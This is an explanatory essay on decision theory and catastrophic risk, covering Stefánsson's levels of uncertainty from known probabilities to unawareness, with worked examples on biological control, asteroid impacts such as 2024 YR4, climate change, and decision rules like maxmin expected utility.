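# Unawareness as a level of uncertainty about catastrophic risk

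## What it means to be unaware of a catastrophic risk

In decision theory, a person is unaware of a possibility when they leave it out of a decision because it has not occurred to them. The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, give the early industrialists as an example. When they decided to burn coal, they could not have considered the chance of warming the whole planet, because the idea of a global greenhouse effect was far beyond the science of their time. Being unaware of a risk differs from not knowing its odds. A shipowner who has no idea how likely a storm is can still ask about storms, insure against them or stay in port.

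A catastrophic risk is a probability above zero, known or unknown, of a catastrophic outcome. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* (2020) orders such risks by how much the decision-maker knows about them. She may have a numerical probability, or know only that the catastrophe is more or less likely than certain other events, or know only that it could happen. If she has never thought of the catastrophe, she is unaware of it, which Stefánsson ranks as the most severe uncertainty. The ranking matters because the rational response to a danger may depend on how severe the uncertainty about it is.

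### A decision with a column missing

Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a table. Steele and Stefánsson do this for a conservationist in Australia who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat the plant or keep uprooting it by hand. The rows of the table are her options, the columns are states of the world (ways things might be that affect how her options turn out), and each cell holds the outcome of one option in one state.

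| | Moth eats the cactus (probability 0.9) | Moth does not eat it (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | Cactus eradicated (utility 10) | Cactus thrives, resources wasted (utility −2) |
| Keep uprooting | Cactus thrives (utility 0) | Cactus thrives (utility 0) |

The probabilities express how confident she is in each state and must add up to one. The utilities measure how desirable she finds each outcome. Steele and Stefánsson give the probabilities but no utilities, so the utilities in the table are only illustrative.

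The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a choice of holidays to show how utilities can in principle be measured. In the example, someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then offer her a lottery between those two cities. If a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, is exactly as good to her as a certain trip to Bangkok, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, and changing them would leave the relative distances between the outcomes the same.

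The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If option A leads to outcomes o₁ to oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

EU(A) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

Releasing the moth has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = 8.8, and uprooting has one of 0. Someone who maximises expected utility therefore releases the moth. Releasing it remains the better choice as long as the chance that it eats the cactus is above one in six, so her estimate of 0.9 could be far too high without changing her decision.

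A reader today will probably notice that the moth might itself become a pest and eat native plants, but the conservationist has not thought of this. Suppose she had, and had moved 0.05 of her 0.9 probability to a new state in which the moth eats both the cactus and the native plants, with a utility of −200. The expected utility of releasing the moth would then be 0.85 × 10 + 0.05 × (−200) + 0.1 × (−2) = −1.7, and she would keep uprooting the cactus. With these utilities, a probability of slightly more than 4 per cent for the new state is enough to reverse her choice, although a large error in the probabilities already in her table would not reverse it.

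The real release in the 1920s went well, and the moth destroyed the cactus. Some other biological controls introduced into Australia ended badly. The conservationist could not have told from the two-column table which kind of case hers was.

Whether the loss of native plants would be a catastrophe depends on the definition, and Stefánsson reviews three without choosing among them. Martin Peterson's definition sets a utility threshold n for each decision-maker and counts any outcome with a utility of n or lower as catastrophic. This threshold has no effect on expected utility, which averages in an outcome just below n the same way as one just above it. Richard Posner defines a catastrophe as a harm "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous" with what went before.

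Ralph Keeney's definition compares risks instead of outcomes. It represents a risk as a pair (p, k), meaning a probability p of k deaths. A risk (p, k) is more catastrophic than (p′, k′) if both have the same expected number of deaths (pk = p′k′) and k is larger than k′. One chance in a million of a million deaths is therefore more catastrophic than one certain death, although each amounts to one expected death. The definition can also apply to other losses, such as species or hectares of forest.

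Keeney's definition needs a value for p, because without one there is no product pk to compare. Stefánsson points out that if a society resolves to treat catastrophic risks as a special category and uses this definition to find them, it gets no answer about artificial intelligence or geoengineering, which people typically class as catastrophic risks. Peterson's and Posner's definitions need only a description of the outcome, so they still work when probabilities are missing. Peterson's is awkward to apply in cases of unawareness, however, because a utility measures how desirable someone considers an outcome. If they have not thought of the outcome, one has to ask what utility they would give it if they did.

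### The levels and their order

At the *precise-probability level*, which Stefánsson calls "quantitative catastrophic risk", the decision-maker knows the probability of the catastrophe as a number. For example, astronomers can calculate with good confidence the probability that an asteroid will hit the Earth. At the *comparative-probability level*, Stefánsson's "qualitative catastrophic risk", she knows only how likely the catastrophe is relative to other events. Stefánsson's example is climate change. The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman put the chance of catastrophic warming at 10 per cent or more, which makes it at least as likely as drawing the only yellow ball from an urn of ten balls.

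The next level is *mere awareness*, in which the decision-maker knows that the catastrophe could happen but can neither assign it a probability nor judge whether it is more or less likely than other events. Stefánsson places human extinction through AI here, arguing that the experts who offer probabilities for it would readily admit to guessing. The lowest level is *unawareness*.

These situations look different in the conservationist's table. If she knows a precise probability for the pest, its column has that number at the top. If she can only compare its probability with those of other events, the column has a remark instead, such as "less likely than a drought". If she is merely aware of the pest, the space for its probability is blank, and if she is unaware of it, the table has no column for it.

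Each better-informed level of uncertainty implies the next. Someone who knows that a catastrophe has a probability of one in six can also compare it with other events. It is as likely as rolling a six with a fair die, and more likely than drawing an ace from a full pack. Making such comparisons in turn requires being aware of the catastrophe. But someone can know that a flood is possible without knowing whether it is more likely than a fire, and can know that it is more likely than a fire without knowing its probability. Someone who is unaware of a catastrophe lacks even the weakest of these kinds of knowledge, which is knowing that it is possible.

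Numerical and comparative judgements of probability overlap. Wagner and Weitzman's 10 per cent, for example, is a number used as a lower bound. Adding an upper bound of 20 per cent would give the decision-maker a range, and comparing the catastrophe with enough urns would narrow that range towards a single figure. The comparative-probability level therefore includes both people who know very little and people who know almost as much as a precise probability would tell them.

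Someone who can assign neither numerical nor comparative probabilities to a catastrophe may be merely aware of it or unaware of it. People often count these as one level, and Stefánsson's own summary encourages this three-level reading by listing numerical probabilities, comparative ones, or neither. Stefánsson also discusses both under one heading, "(Un)awareness of catastrophic risk", and leaves mere awareness out when ranking the levels by severity. The chain of entailments places mere awareness below comparison and above unawareness. It should be a separate level because someone who is merely aware of a catastrophe can still take it into account when she compares the worst outcomes of her options, waits for more information, or picks an option that is easy to change later. She cannot do this if the catastrophe has not occurred to her.

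These levels describe what a particular person or institution knows about a particular danger. The same government may have a numerical probability for an asteroid impact, have a rough comparison of likelihoods for climate change, and be unaware of another danger that is already approaching.

### Missing concepts and lapses of attention

According to Steele and Stefánsson, a person is aware of a possibility in a given situation if and only if she could factor it into her decision in that situation without gathering more evidence or reflecting further.

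Unawareness covers much more than the industrialists' case. At one extreme, people lack the concept altogether, as everyone lacked the concept of an electron before the late nineteenth century. In other cases, the component ideas are familiar but nobody has combined them, which is how Steele and Stefánsson describe the greenhouse effect "at the global level". A person choosing a career who thinks carefully about pay, hours and prestige but forgets about health is also unaware of the health risks for the purposes of that decision, even though she would recognise them at once if a friend mentioned them. Steele and Stefánsson say that the line between missing concepts and absent-mindedness is far from sharp where decisions are concerned.

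Steele and Stefánsson count forgetting a possibility as unawareness, though they accept that researchers with other purposes may want a narrower notion that excludes such mistakes. Their notion is relative to the decision at hand, and depends on which possibilities a person can bring to bear on it. The conservationist has views about her friends and family, but these play no part in her thinking about the cactus. A forgotten danger and an unthinkable one have the same effect on her choice, because the table has no column for either. This wide definition seems right for explaining how decisions go wrong. It is less helpful for preventing that, because a checklist may remind someone of a forgotten danger but could not have included global warming in 1800.

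### Suspecting a gap and suspecting nothing

Stefánsson further divides unawareness into two kinds. In *conscious unawareness*, the decision-maker suspects that there are relevant possibilities she has not thought of. In *full unawareness*, she is missing a possibility and does not suspect it. A conservationist who has heard of other imported animals running wild, and thinks something unforeseen could also go wrong with the moth, is consciously unaware. She suspects that she has missed something but cannot say what, and if she could name the danger, she would be aware of it. A colleague who thinks the two-column table is complete is fully unaware.

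Stefánsson holds that conscious unawareness raises hard questions about rational choice but full unawareness does not. If a person does not know that her choice might end in some catastrophe, and does not suspect that she has overlooked anything, it seems meaningless to ask how she should respond to that catastrophe. One can ask whether she was rationally permitted to be so unaware, but that is a question about rational belief. "Should" here is subjective, meaning that it concerns what makes sense given the person's own beliefs and desires. The argument is compatible with saying that, in an objective sense, the industrialists should have burned less coal.

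But people also choose how hard to look for dangers. A company can decide whether to pay for an outside review of its plans, and whether it ends up fully unaware of some danger may depend on that decision. If the managers skip the review despite an inkling that plans of this kind tend to bring surprises, they are consciously unaware when they decide, and one can criticise their choice. If they had no inkling, they saw nothing for a review to find. One can then criticise only their lack of an inkling, which is a criticism of what they believed, as Stefánsson says.

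What people believe about their own unawareness still affects what they do. Steele and Stefánsson observe that people can learn which situations are likely to produce surprises, even though nobody can predict what the surprise will be. A conservationist who knew of several failed introductions had evidence that her list might be incomplete. If she had drawn that conclusion, she would have been consciously unaware and could have decided whether to wait. Because of her mistaken belief, she never considered that choice.

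Lapses of attention are a harder case for the argument. A person who forgets a familiar danger might have remembered it after another minute's thought, and taking that minute is something people do or fail to do. Stefánsson, writing about risks with comparative probabilities, suggests that one can see postponement as a "meta-decision", a decision to wait before even formulating the problem. One can judge such a decision by the stakes and the time available, without mentioning the forgotten danger. So one can ask whether it was rational for a fully unaware person to stop thinking when she did. But one cannot ask how, from her own point of view, she should have dealt with the particular danger she forgot, and Stefánsson's argument holds if it is limited to that question.

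### Earlier accounts of the unforeseen

The best-known earlier distinction comes from the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for uncertainty that one can measure, by calculation or from the statistics of past cases. He used "uncertainty" for the kind one cannot measure, generally because the situation is too nearly unique to group with similar cases. Knight's risk corresponds to the precise-probability level, while his uncertainty combines the levels of comparative probability and mere awareness.

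Unawareness has at most a minor place in Knight's scheme. After listing five ways in which people differ in dealing with an uncertain future, he uses a single sentence to add a sixth factor "for completeness", namely events so revolutionary, and so unexpected by anyone, that failing to foresee them could hardly be called an error of judgement. This suggests an answer to Stefánsson's question about belief, at least for extreme cases, because if Knight is right, the early industrialists made no mistake even in what they believed.

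Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde argue in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty* that economists in this tradition have mostly written about possibilities that people have already imagined. They revisit the examples John Maynard Keynes gave in 1937 of matters about which "we simply do not know". Two of these were the prospect of a European war, which either happens or does not, and the price of copper twenty years later, which will be some number. Anyone can list the possible outcomes in these cases but cannot give them probabilities. Faulkner and colleagues find that only two of Keynes's examples, the weather and the position of private wealth-holders in 1970, leave real room for possibilities no one has imagined. Both are open-ended questions about complicated systems. They conclude that a gap in the list of possibilities is a separate variety of uncertainty, which Knight and Keynes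 mostly passed over.

Another economist, G. L. S. Shackle, put such gaps at the centre of his theory. Derbyshire (2026) explains the reasoning in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*. Probabilities have to add up to one across a complete list of possibilities. Since nobody can complete the list, an analyst must close it with a "residual hypothesis", a catch-all entry for everything not yet thought of. But nobody can know what probability to give that entry. If the probability is too low, each newly discovered possibility forces the analyst to cut the probabilities of the old ones, and a serious danger may lose attention only because someone discovered another.

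Shackle's remedy was to replace probability with degrees of surprise. His decision-maker asks how surprised she would be if an outcome occurred, from zero for one that seems perfectly possible to a maximum for one she thinks impossible. These degrees do not have to add up to a fixed total, so she can add a new possibility to her list without changing the ratings of the others. But without weights that add up to one, she cannot calculate the average on which expected utility depends, so Shackle has her concentrate on the most striking good and bad outcomes of each option. The remedy also presupposes that she is consciously unaware, meaning she suspects that her list is incomplete, because a fully unaware person sees no reason to add a residual hypothesis.

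*Types of Uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler 2013) gives the account closest to Stefánsson's. It uses the term "state space uncertainty" for the position of someone who is not sure how to draw up a complete list of states. She must realise that she may be missing something, so the term matches conscious unawareness. Bradley and Drechsler classify uncertainty along three dimensions, whereas Stefánsson uses one. *Severity* runs from certainty, through mild and severe uncertainty, to ignorance. *Object* separates questions about the actual world from questions about what would happen if things were otherwise. *Nature* separates uncertainty about what is the case, about what could be the case, and about what is desirable. Uncertainty about whether the moth will eat the cactus is empirical, because it concerns what is the case. Modal uncertainty concerns what could be the case, such as what else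 the moth might do, and unawareness is its most severe form.

### A degree of uncertainty or another kind of ignorance

Stefánsson puts unawareness at the opposite end of the scale from known probabilities, while Bradley and Drechsler put it on a different scale. The disagreement would be merely verbal if one could always convert unawareness into ordinary uncertainty, and Bradley and Drechsler examine whether one can. If the conservationist adds a state called "any other contingency", her list of states becomes complete by construction. But she has no basis for giving the new state a probability, and she does not know what either of her options would lead to if it occurred. Bradley and Drechsler compare this kind of move to sweeping dirt from under one part of the carpet to another, where it makes a bigger mound. They doubt that the conversion works at all if she may be missing consequences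 as well as states.

The economist Evan Piermont argues for a stronger conclusion, that any attempt to model unawareness as uncertainty will fail, however complex the model. He studies a decision-maker who is unaware of some of her options, and how her preferences change as her awareness does. He argues that uncertainty models fail because unawareness leaves distinct patterns in those preferences. In a paper on decisions that transform a person's life, Steele and Stefánsson likewise distinguish expecting to become aware of new possibilities from not knowing which possible outcome will arise.

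Stefánsson's scale seems sound as an ordering of information. Someone who is unaware of a danger knows less about it than someone who is merely aware of it, who in turn knows less than someone with a comparison or a number. But "severe uncertainty" is an odd name for full unawareness, since a fully unaware person feels no uncertainty about the danger and may be entirely confident in her plans. The steps between levels also differ. Moving from mere awareness to a comparison, or from a comparison to a number, takes better evidence on a question she is already asking, while moving from unawareness to awareness requires her to think of the question. Conscious unawareness falls somewhere in between. It behaves partly like an extreme degree of uncertainty, because she can ask whether her list of possibilities is complete and be more or less confident of the answer. Full unawareness looks like a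 different kind of ignorance, which belongs on the scale mainly because of how it affects decisions.

The level of uncertainty about a danger depends on who faces it. Faulkner and colleagues illustrate this with roulette. A European wheel has pockets numbered 1 to 36 and a 0, and an American wheel also has a 00. A gambler who has only ever seen European wheels sits down at an American one without imagining that 00 could come up, while the croupier knows that it does so once in 38 spins on average.

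Another player knows both kinds of wheel and wrongly believes that this one is European. He has thought of 00 and ruled it out. He is aware of it in Steele and Stefánsson's sense because he could include it in his calculations, though he would give it a probability of zero. The levels rank what people know, so his mistaken zero does not put him at the precise-probability level, and he is no better prepared for 00 than the gambler who has never heard of it. Europeans were once in the same position with black swans. They had treated them as a byword for the impossible since Roman times, until a Dutch expedition under Willem de Vlamingh found some in Western Australia in the late seventeenth century.

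For most of a century, different people were at different levels of uncertainty about global warming. Scientists discovered during the nineteenth century that human activity could change the climate through the greenhouse effect, but the danger became widely known only in the 1970s. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought imported coal was a viable alternative, and the country's effect on the climate played no part in the decision. Steele and Stefánsson say that choosing hydropower was arguably right, but that the people who chose it were unaware of one of the best reasons for doing so. By their definition, those people were as unaware as the early industrialists had been, although some scientists could have told them about the risk by 1904.

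## Asteroids and climate change: risks that can be assessed

When a decision-maker knows the probability of a catastrophe, she can include the catastrophe in an expected-utility calculation like any other outcome. Stefánsson's example is an asteroid impact. Astronomers now publish impact probabilities to several decimal places, but fifty years ago hardly anyone treated asteroids as a danger.

### How astronomers came to calculate the risk

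The planetary scientist Clark Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, describes the threat as "virtually unknown" before about 1980. Astronomers found the first asteroid in 1801 and the first one known to cross the Earth's orbit in 1932. In 1941 the Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson wrote about the prospect of such an object, a few miles wide, hitting the Earth, and a few other eminent scientists made similar remarks over the next three decades. In the late 1960s an engineering class at MIT worked out what to do if the asteroid Icarus were on a collision course, but according to Chapman the study led nowhere. Like Iceland's engineers in 1904, disaster planners could have learned about the danger from a few scientists.

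The most famous evidence came from *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction* (Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues, 1980), a study that began as an attempt to find out how long a centimetre of clay in the Italian Apennines had taken to form. The clay dates from the extinction of the dinosaurs, 65 million years ago. Iridium is scarce in the Earth's crust and much more abundant in meteorites, whose dust settles slowly on the sea floor, so the team hoped to estimate the time from the amount of iridium in the clay. Of the 28 elements they measured, 27 varied in much the same way across the Cretaceous-Tertiary boundary, but iridium rose to about 30 times its background level. Two layers of clay from slightly below the boundary contained no detectable iridium, which suggested that clay does not simply collect it. Iridium increased about 160 times in samples from Denmark and about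 20 times in samples from New Zealand. The team argued against a nearby supernova as the source and proposed an asteroid about 10 kilometres across, which would have thrown up enough dust to darken the sky for several years and suppress photosynthesis.

Estimates of the present danger came mostly from other research. Planetary scientists counted craters on the Moon and dated its surface with rocks from the Apollo missions to estimate how often objects strike the Earth and Moon. In June 1980 a panel of NASA advisers proposed an investigation of the hazard, and a workshop at Snowmass, Colorado, roughly assessed it the following summer. Chapman, who took part, knows of no evidence that the Alvarez work prompted the NASA study. The workshop's report was never published because its chairman, Eugene Shoemaker, did not finish it. In 1988 a conference on mass extinctions initially rejected an abstract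 by Chapman and a colleague about present-day impacts, partly out of concern that it would distort the discussion of the dinosaurs.

Chapman puts the chance that an object more than a kilometre wide will hit the Earth at about one in a thousand per century. This figure includes asteroids that nobody has seen. A planner can therefore list "impact by an undiscovered asteroid" and give it a probability, which they can't do for a danger nobody has imagined. Finding the objects changes that probability. A NASA committee reasoned in 1992 that if astronomers found three-quarters of the dangerous objects, and none was on course to hit the Earth soon, the remaining hazard would be a quarter of the original.

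The surveys have since achieved much of this. The European Space Agency's (ESA's) *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered!* (2025) counts about a thousand known near-Earth asteroids at the start of the century and 15,000 in 2016. By 16 November 2026 ESA listed 43,112. NASA reported in August 2025 that astronomers had found 874 asteroids wider than a kilometre and had perhaps 50 left to find. They had found 11,373 wider than 140 metres, roughly the size that could destroy a city, and had an estimated 14,000 left to find. According to The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids*, Congress ordered NASA in 2005 to find 90 per cent of these by 2020. The search should speed up now that the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile has begun its survey, as ESA's *Newsletter July 2026* (2026) reports. NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) gives September 2027 as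 the earliest launch date for an infrared telescope designed for the same task.

### The changing odds for 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Kofler's *Near Earth Asteroids* recounts what followed, as seen from inside the UN's space office. By 29 January 2025, the probability that the asteroid would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 was 1.3 per cent. This exceeded the 1 per cent threshold for international warnings, and the UN, for the first time, formally notified its member states of a possible impact. Later measurements put the asteroid's width at about 60 metres, large enough to cause severe blast damage up to 80 kilometres from the point of impact.

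NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the estimated chance of the asteroid hitting Earth reached 3.1 per cent on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. New observations lowered it to 1.5 per cent the next day, 0.28 per cent the day after and 0.004 per cent by 24 February.

The asteroid's orbit had not changed. A few weeks of observations are compatible with many slightly different orbits, so astronomers could only calculate a region where the asteroid might be on the critical date. The impact probability depends on how much of that region the Earth takes up. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely positions and 13 of them would mean a collision, a probability of 1.3 per cent. If new observations rule out 580 of the misses, 13 of the remaining 420 positions are hits, and the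 probability rises to 3.1 per cent. The next night's observations may rule out all 13. The rise in February was therefore no reason to expect a further rise, and even at the peak the odds were about 31 to 1 against an impact.

NASA (2026) has also ruled out an impact with the Moon. The chance of one stood at 4.3 per cent until the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again on 18 and 26 February 2026. NASA now expects the asteroid to pass the Moon at a distance of 21,200 kilometres.

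Stefánsson says that for practical purposes we can treat the probability of an asteroid impact as objective, meaning roughly that anyone who learns it should adopt it as their own degree of confidence. The case of 2024 YR4 supports this advice, but the word "objective" needs some care, because the asteroid was always on course to miss and the 3.1 per cent probability of impact described what astronomers knew about it. That was still the right figure to use in February 2025, because three separate centres analysed the observations and Kofler reports that they verified the calculations independently. The figure covered only the chance of a collision. The possible impact sites ran from the eastern Pacific to South Asia, so the asteroid might have destroyed a city or landed in empty ocean. A precise figure can also be wrong. In March 1998, astronomers announced a possible impact by a mile-wide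 asteroid and had to correct the announcement a day later.

### Continuity, linearity and very small risks

Stefánsson asks whether maximising expected utility is the right response to a catastrophic risk, even when the probabilities are known. One difficulty is *continuity*. Expected utility theory implies that any catastrophe is worth risking for a small gain if the gain is likely enough. His example is a project that would raise global GDP by 0.1 per cent but might cause human extinction. Suppose the status quo has a utility of 0, the extra GDP a utility of 1, and extinction a utility of minus one trillion. The project then has a positive expected utility if the risk of extinction is below about one in a trillion. Assigning extinction a lower utility would reduce the acceptable risk, but no finite utility would reduce it to zero.

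Stefánsson replies that people make such trades all the time. Someone who crosses the road to pick up a $10 bill accepts a slight risk of death for a modest gain. The comparison is imperfect, because the pedestrian risks only her own life, while the project would put everyone at risk without their consent. But one could object to imposing risks on others without rejecting continuity.

It is also hard to reject continuity only for catastrophes. In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson considers someone who wants to maximise a continuous quantity, such as lifetime income. He argues that if her preferences are transitive (preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C) and satisfy a weak principle about trade-offs, she cannot accept continuity in easy cases and reject it in catastrophic ones, as many people intuitively do. Roughly, many small drops in income separate a comfortable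 life from ruin, and accepting a little risk at each step commits her to accepting some risk of ruin.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas find a similar problem for theories of risk in general, which must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormously better, and a timid one allows people to pass up gains of any size to avoid a tiny extra risk. Someone who refuses any additional risk of extinction, whatever the benefit, is timid in this sense. She can hold that view, but it would also rule out many projects that she would probably want to allow.

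Expected utility is also *linear* in probability. Reducing the chance of a catastrophe from 0.51 to 0.50 is worth as much as reducing it from 0.01 to 0, because each change lowers the probability by 0.01. If the catastrophe has a utility of −80 and avoiding it has a utility of 0, each reduction is worth 0.01 × 80 = 0.8. Many people would pay more for the second reduction because it removes the danger. Stefánsson leaves open whether we should value the two equally.

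Linearity can be defended by imagining a hundred equally likely futures. Reducing the number of catastrophic futures from 51 to 50 saves one future, and so does reducing it from one to none. Complete safety may also have additional benefits. Once an impact by 2024 YR4 was practically ruled out, governments could stop preparing for it and people in its possible path could stop worrying. Expected utility theory can include those benefits in the outcomes. Someone who has counted them and still prefers eliminating the last 1 per cent of risk to reducing it from 51 to 50 per cent disagrees with the theory itself, and she cannot be proved wrong by arithmetic alone.

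Regulators and courts often ignore very small risks, or treat them differently from larger ones, under the label *de minimis*. Perfectly rational and informed people would not need a cutoff, but it saves real people time and money. Stefánsson mentions the worry that if catastrophes can be bad without limit, as Weitzman assumes, even a tiny probability of one may matter a great deal. The philosopher John Broome questions that assumption because we are a finite species on a finite planet.

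Stefánsson also gives an objection that holds even if there is a limit. A regulator who considers chemicals one at a time may find that each one's risk falls below the cutoff, although together they pose a substantial risk. Suppose the cutoff is one in a million, and the regulator approves 10,000 chemicals, each with an independent chance of 0.9 in a million of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then almost 1 per cent. The regulator could apply the cutoff to the whole group instead, but would then have to estimate all the small risks, which the cutoff is supposed to make unnecessary.

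Astronomers avoid this problem by keeping small risks on record. On 16 November 2026, ESA had 2,215 asteroids on its risk list, and it says the impact probabilities for such objects are typically far below 1 per cent. Its software updates these probabilities whenever new observations arrive. Astronomers use the 1 per cent threshold to decide when to warn governments, and they keep tracking asteroids below it.

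### Climate catastrophe: a comparison or a range of numbers?

Nobody can calculate the chance of a climate catastrophe the way astronomers calculate orbits. Stefánsson uses an estimate of at least 10 per cent from Wagner and Weitzman's *Climate Shock*. Insurance Journal (2015) explains how they reached it. The atmosphere contained 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide before industrialisation, and the International Energy Agency projected 700 by 2100 without drastic action. Using research on how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide, Wagner and Weitzman estimated an 11 per cent chance that this concentration would warm the planet by more than 11 degrees Fahrenheit, or about 6 degrees Celsius. An article on Wagner's website, *What we know — and what we don't — about global warming*, gives the chance as "at least about a 10 percent chance".

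Stefánsson's comparison with the yellow ball in the urn places the probability of the catastrophe between 0.1 and 1, so it is equivalent to a numerical interval. A comparison gives no such interval if the other event also has no known probability, as when someone judges a climate catastrophe more likely than a world war.

Wagner and Weitzman estimated the chance of a certain amount of warming, but Stefánsson cites their estimate as the chance of catastrophic social and economic consequences. Getting from the first to the second requires judging how much harm the warming would do. The publisher's summary of *Climate Shock* calls the possible catastrophe "beyond anything we could imagine", and if that is true, some of the harm belongs at the level of unawareness.

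More recent research suggests that the original figure for extreme warming is too high. When Wagner and Weitzman wrote, scientists thought that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would probably warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius, a range that had not narrowed since the late 1970s. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, narrowed it to between 2.5 and 4 degrees. Expectations about emissions have also changed. A scenario sheet from Columbia Business School describes a middle pathway, SSP2-4.5, as the most "probable". This pathway leads to somewhat lower concentrations than Wagner and Weitzman assumed. Both changes reduce the chance of warming by more than 6 degrees.

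They do not reduce the chance of a catastrophe by the same amount, because the expected harm from a given amount of warming has increased. A commenter on *The Precipice Revisited*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, points out that the IPCC's 2022 assessment placed several serious impacts at lower temperatures than its 2014 assessment did, in some cases by about a degree, though the commenter also advises some scepticism about the IPCC's chart. The narrower range rules out some of the mildest outcomes as well as some of the worst, and Bloomberg Green's *Climate Alarm is Not Alarmism* argues that the new findings strengthen the case for climate policy now. Treating 10 per cent as a firm lower bound for either extreme warming or catastrophe would be unwise today, but the figure still illustrates how to choose with a range of probabilities.

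### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Suppose a government can cut emissions now or wait. Cutting has a guaranteed utility of −10. Waiting has a utility of 0 if no catastrophe comes and −80 if one does. Stefánsson considers a case in which the probability of a climate catastrophe is between 10 and 20 per cent. The expected utilities at each end of that range are as follows.

| | Probability of catastrophe 0.1 | Probability of catastrophe 0.2 |
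|---|---|---|
| Cut emissions | −10 | −10 |
| Wait | −8 | −16 |

Maximising expected utility gives no single answer here, because waiting is better if the probability is below 0.125 and cutting is better if it is above. Under the *maxmin expected utility* rule, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, the government finds the lowest expected utility each option can have within the range and picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. The lowest figure is −10 for cutting and −16 for waiting, so the government cuts emissions. If the range shrinks to a single probability, the rule becomes the same as maximising expected utility.

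Stefánsson thinks maxmin expected utility is arguably too cautious, since it ignores everything except the least favourable probability. A weighted version also takes the most favourable one into account. If the government gives weight *a* to the worst case and 1 − *a* to the best, the value of waiting is

−16*a* − 8(1 − *a*) = −8 − 8*a*.

This is below −10 when *a* is greater than 0.25, so a government that gives the worst case more than a quarter of the weight cuts emissions. The weight reflects how pessimistic a government is, so two governments with the same evidence may choose differently.

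The upper limit also matters. If the government knows only that the probability is at least 0.1, the worst case for waiting is −80, and it will cut emissions if *a* is above about 0.03. If new research lowered the range to between 0.02 and 0.1, waiting would have an expected utility between −8 and −1.6, and the government would wait whatever the value of *a*.

That last result depends on treating warming without a catastrophe as harmless. If ordinary climate damage gives waiting a utility of −5 even when no catastrophe comes, the expected utility of waiting is between −20 and −12.5 over the original range of probabilities, and cutting emissions is better at every probability in that range. The government then doesn't need a special rule for uncertainty. This relates to the question in the *Bloomberg Green* column of whether the case for action rests on unlikely extremes or on damage that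 scientists already expect.

Some people respond to this kind of uncertainty by applying the precautionary principle, which calls for special care when the science is uncertain and an action could cause a catastrophe.

### Choosing without probabilities, and putting off the choice

With mere awareness, there is not even a range of probabilities. Stefánsson suggests that someone in this position might use *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Unlike maxmin expected utility, maximin uses no probabilities. The worst outcome is −10 if the government cuts emissions and −80 if it waits, so under maximin it cuts emissions.

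Maximin would do the same if cutting had a utility of −79, or if the catastrophe were in fact extremely unlikely. It also gives no guidance when every option has the same worst outcome. Stefánsson's example of mere awareness is human extinction through AI. If a government thinks extinction is possible whether or not it restricts AI, it cannot use maximin to decide whether to restrict it.

The government might also postpone its decision, as the space agencies did with the asteroid 2024 YR4. Kofler reports that their advisory group on asteroid missions met in late January and early February 2025, when the probability of impact had already passed the group's threshold of 1 per cent, and concluded that it was too early to plan a specific mission. The group kept monitoring the asteroid, and within weeks a mission was no longer needed. The agencies lost little by waiting because the possible impact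 was almost eight years away and new observations kept arriving.

Waiting is less attractive if the problem gets worse in the meantime. Suppose that by waiting the government will find out whether a climate catastrophe is coming, and will still be able to prevent it. If prevention will cost no more than it does now, waiting has an expected utility of between −2 and −1, which is much better than cutting emissions now. But emissions accumulate, and late prevention may cost far more. If late prevention has a utility of −60, waiting has an expected utility of between −12 and −6, and a government that uses maxmin expected utility will cut emissions now.

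When postponement is impossible or too expensive, Stefánsson suggests valuing *flexibility* instead, which means choosing an option that will be easy to adapt to new evidence. The government could give up 1 unit of utility now to develop clean technology, which would reduce the utility lost in preventing the catastrophe later from 60 units to 25. This option has an expected utility of between −6 and −3.5, which is better than either cutting emissions now or waiting. Tests of asteroid deflection have a similar value. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about 33 minutes. The test made deflection a more realistic response if astronomers find an asteroid on a collision course, without committing anyone to deflecting a particular one.

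Suppose that cutting emissions could lead to an outcome with a utility of −200 that nobody in the government has thought of. An expected-utility calculation would leave it out, because it includes only the outcomes on the government's list. Maxmin expected utility and its weighted form repeat that calculation with different probabilities, and maximin compares the options' worst outcomes from the same list. Each rule would therefore give the same answer as before. But if officials suspect that their list is incomplete, they have a reason to postpone the decision or choose a reversible option, even though they cannot say what is missing. To calculate how much delay or flexibility is worth, they would again need outcomes and probabilities.

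## Solar geoengineering: deciding when unknown effects are expected

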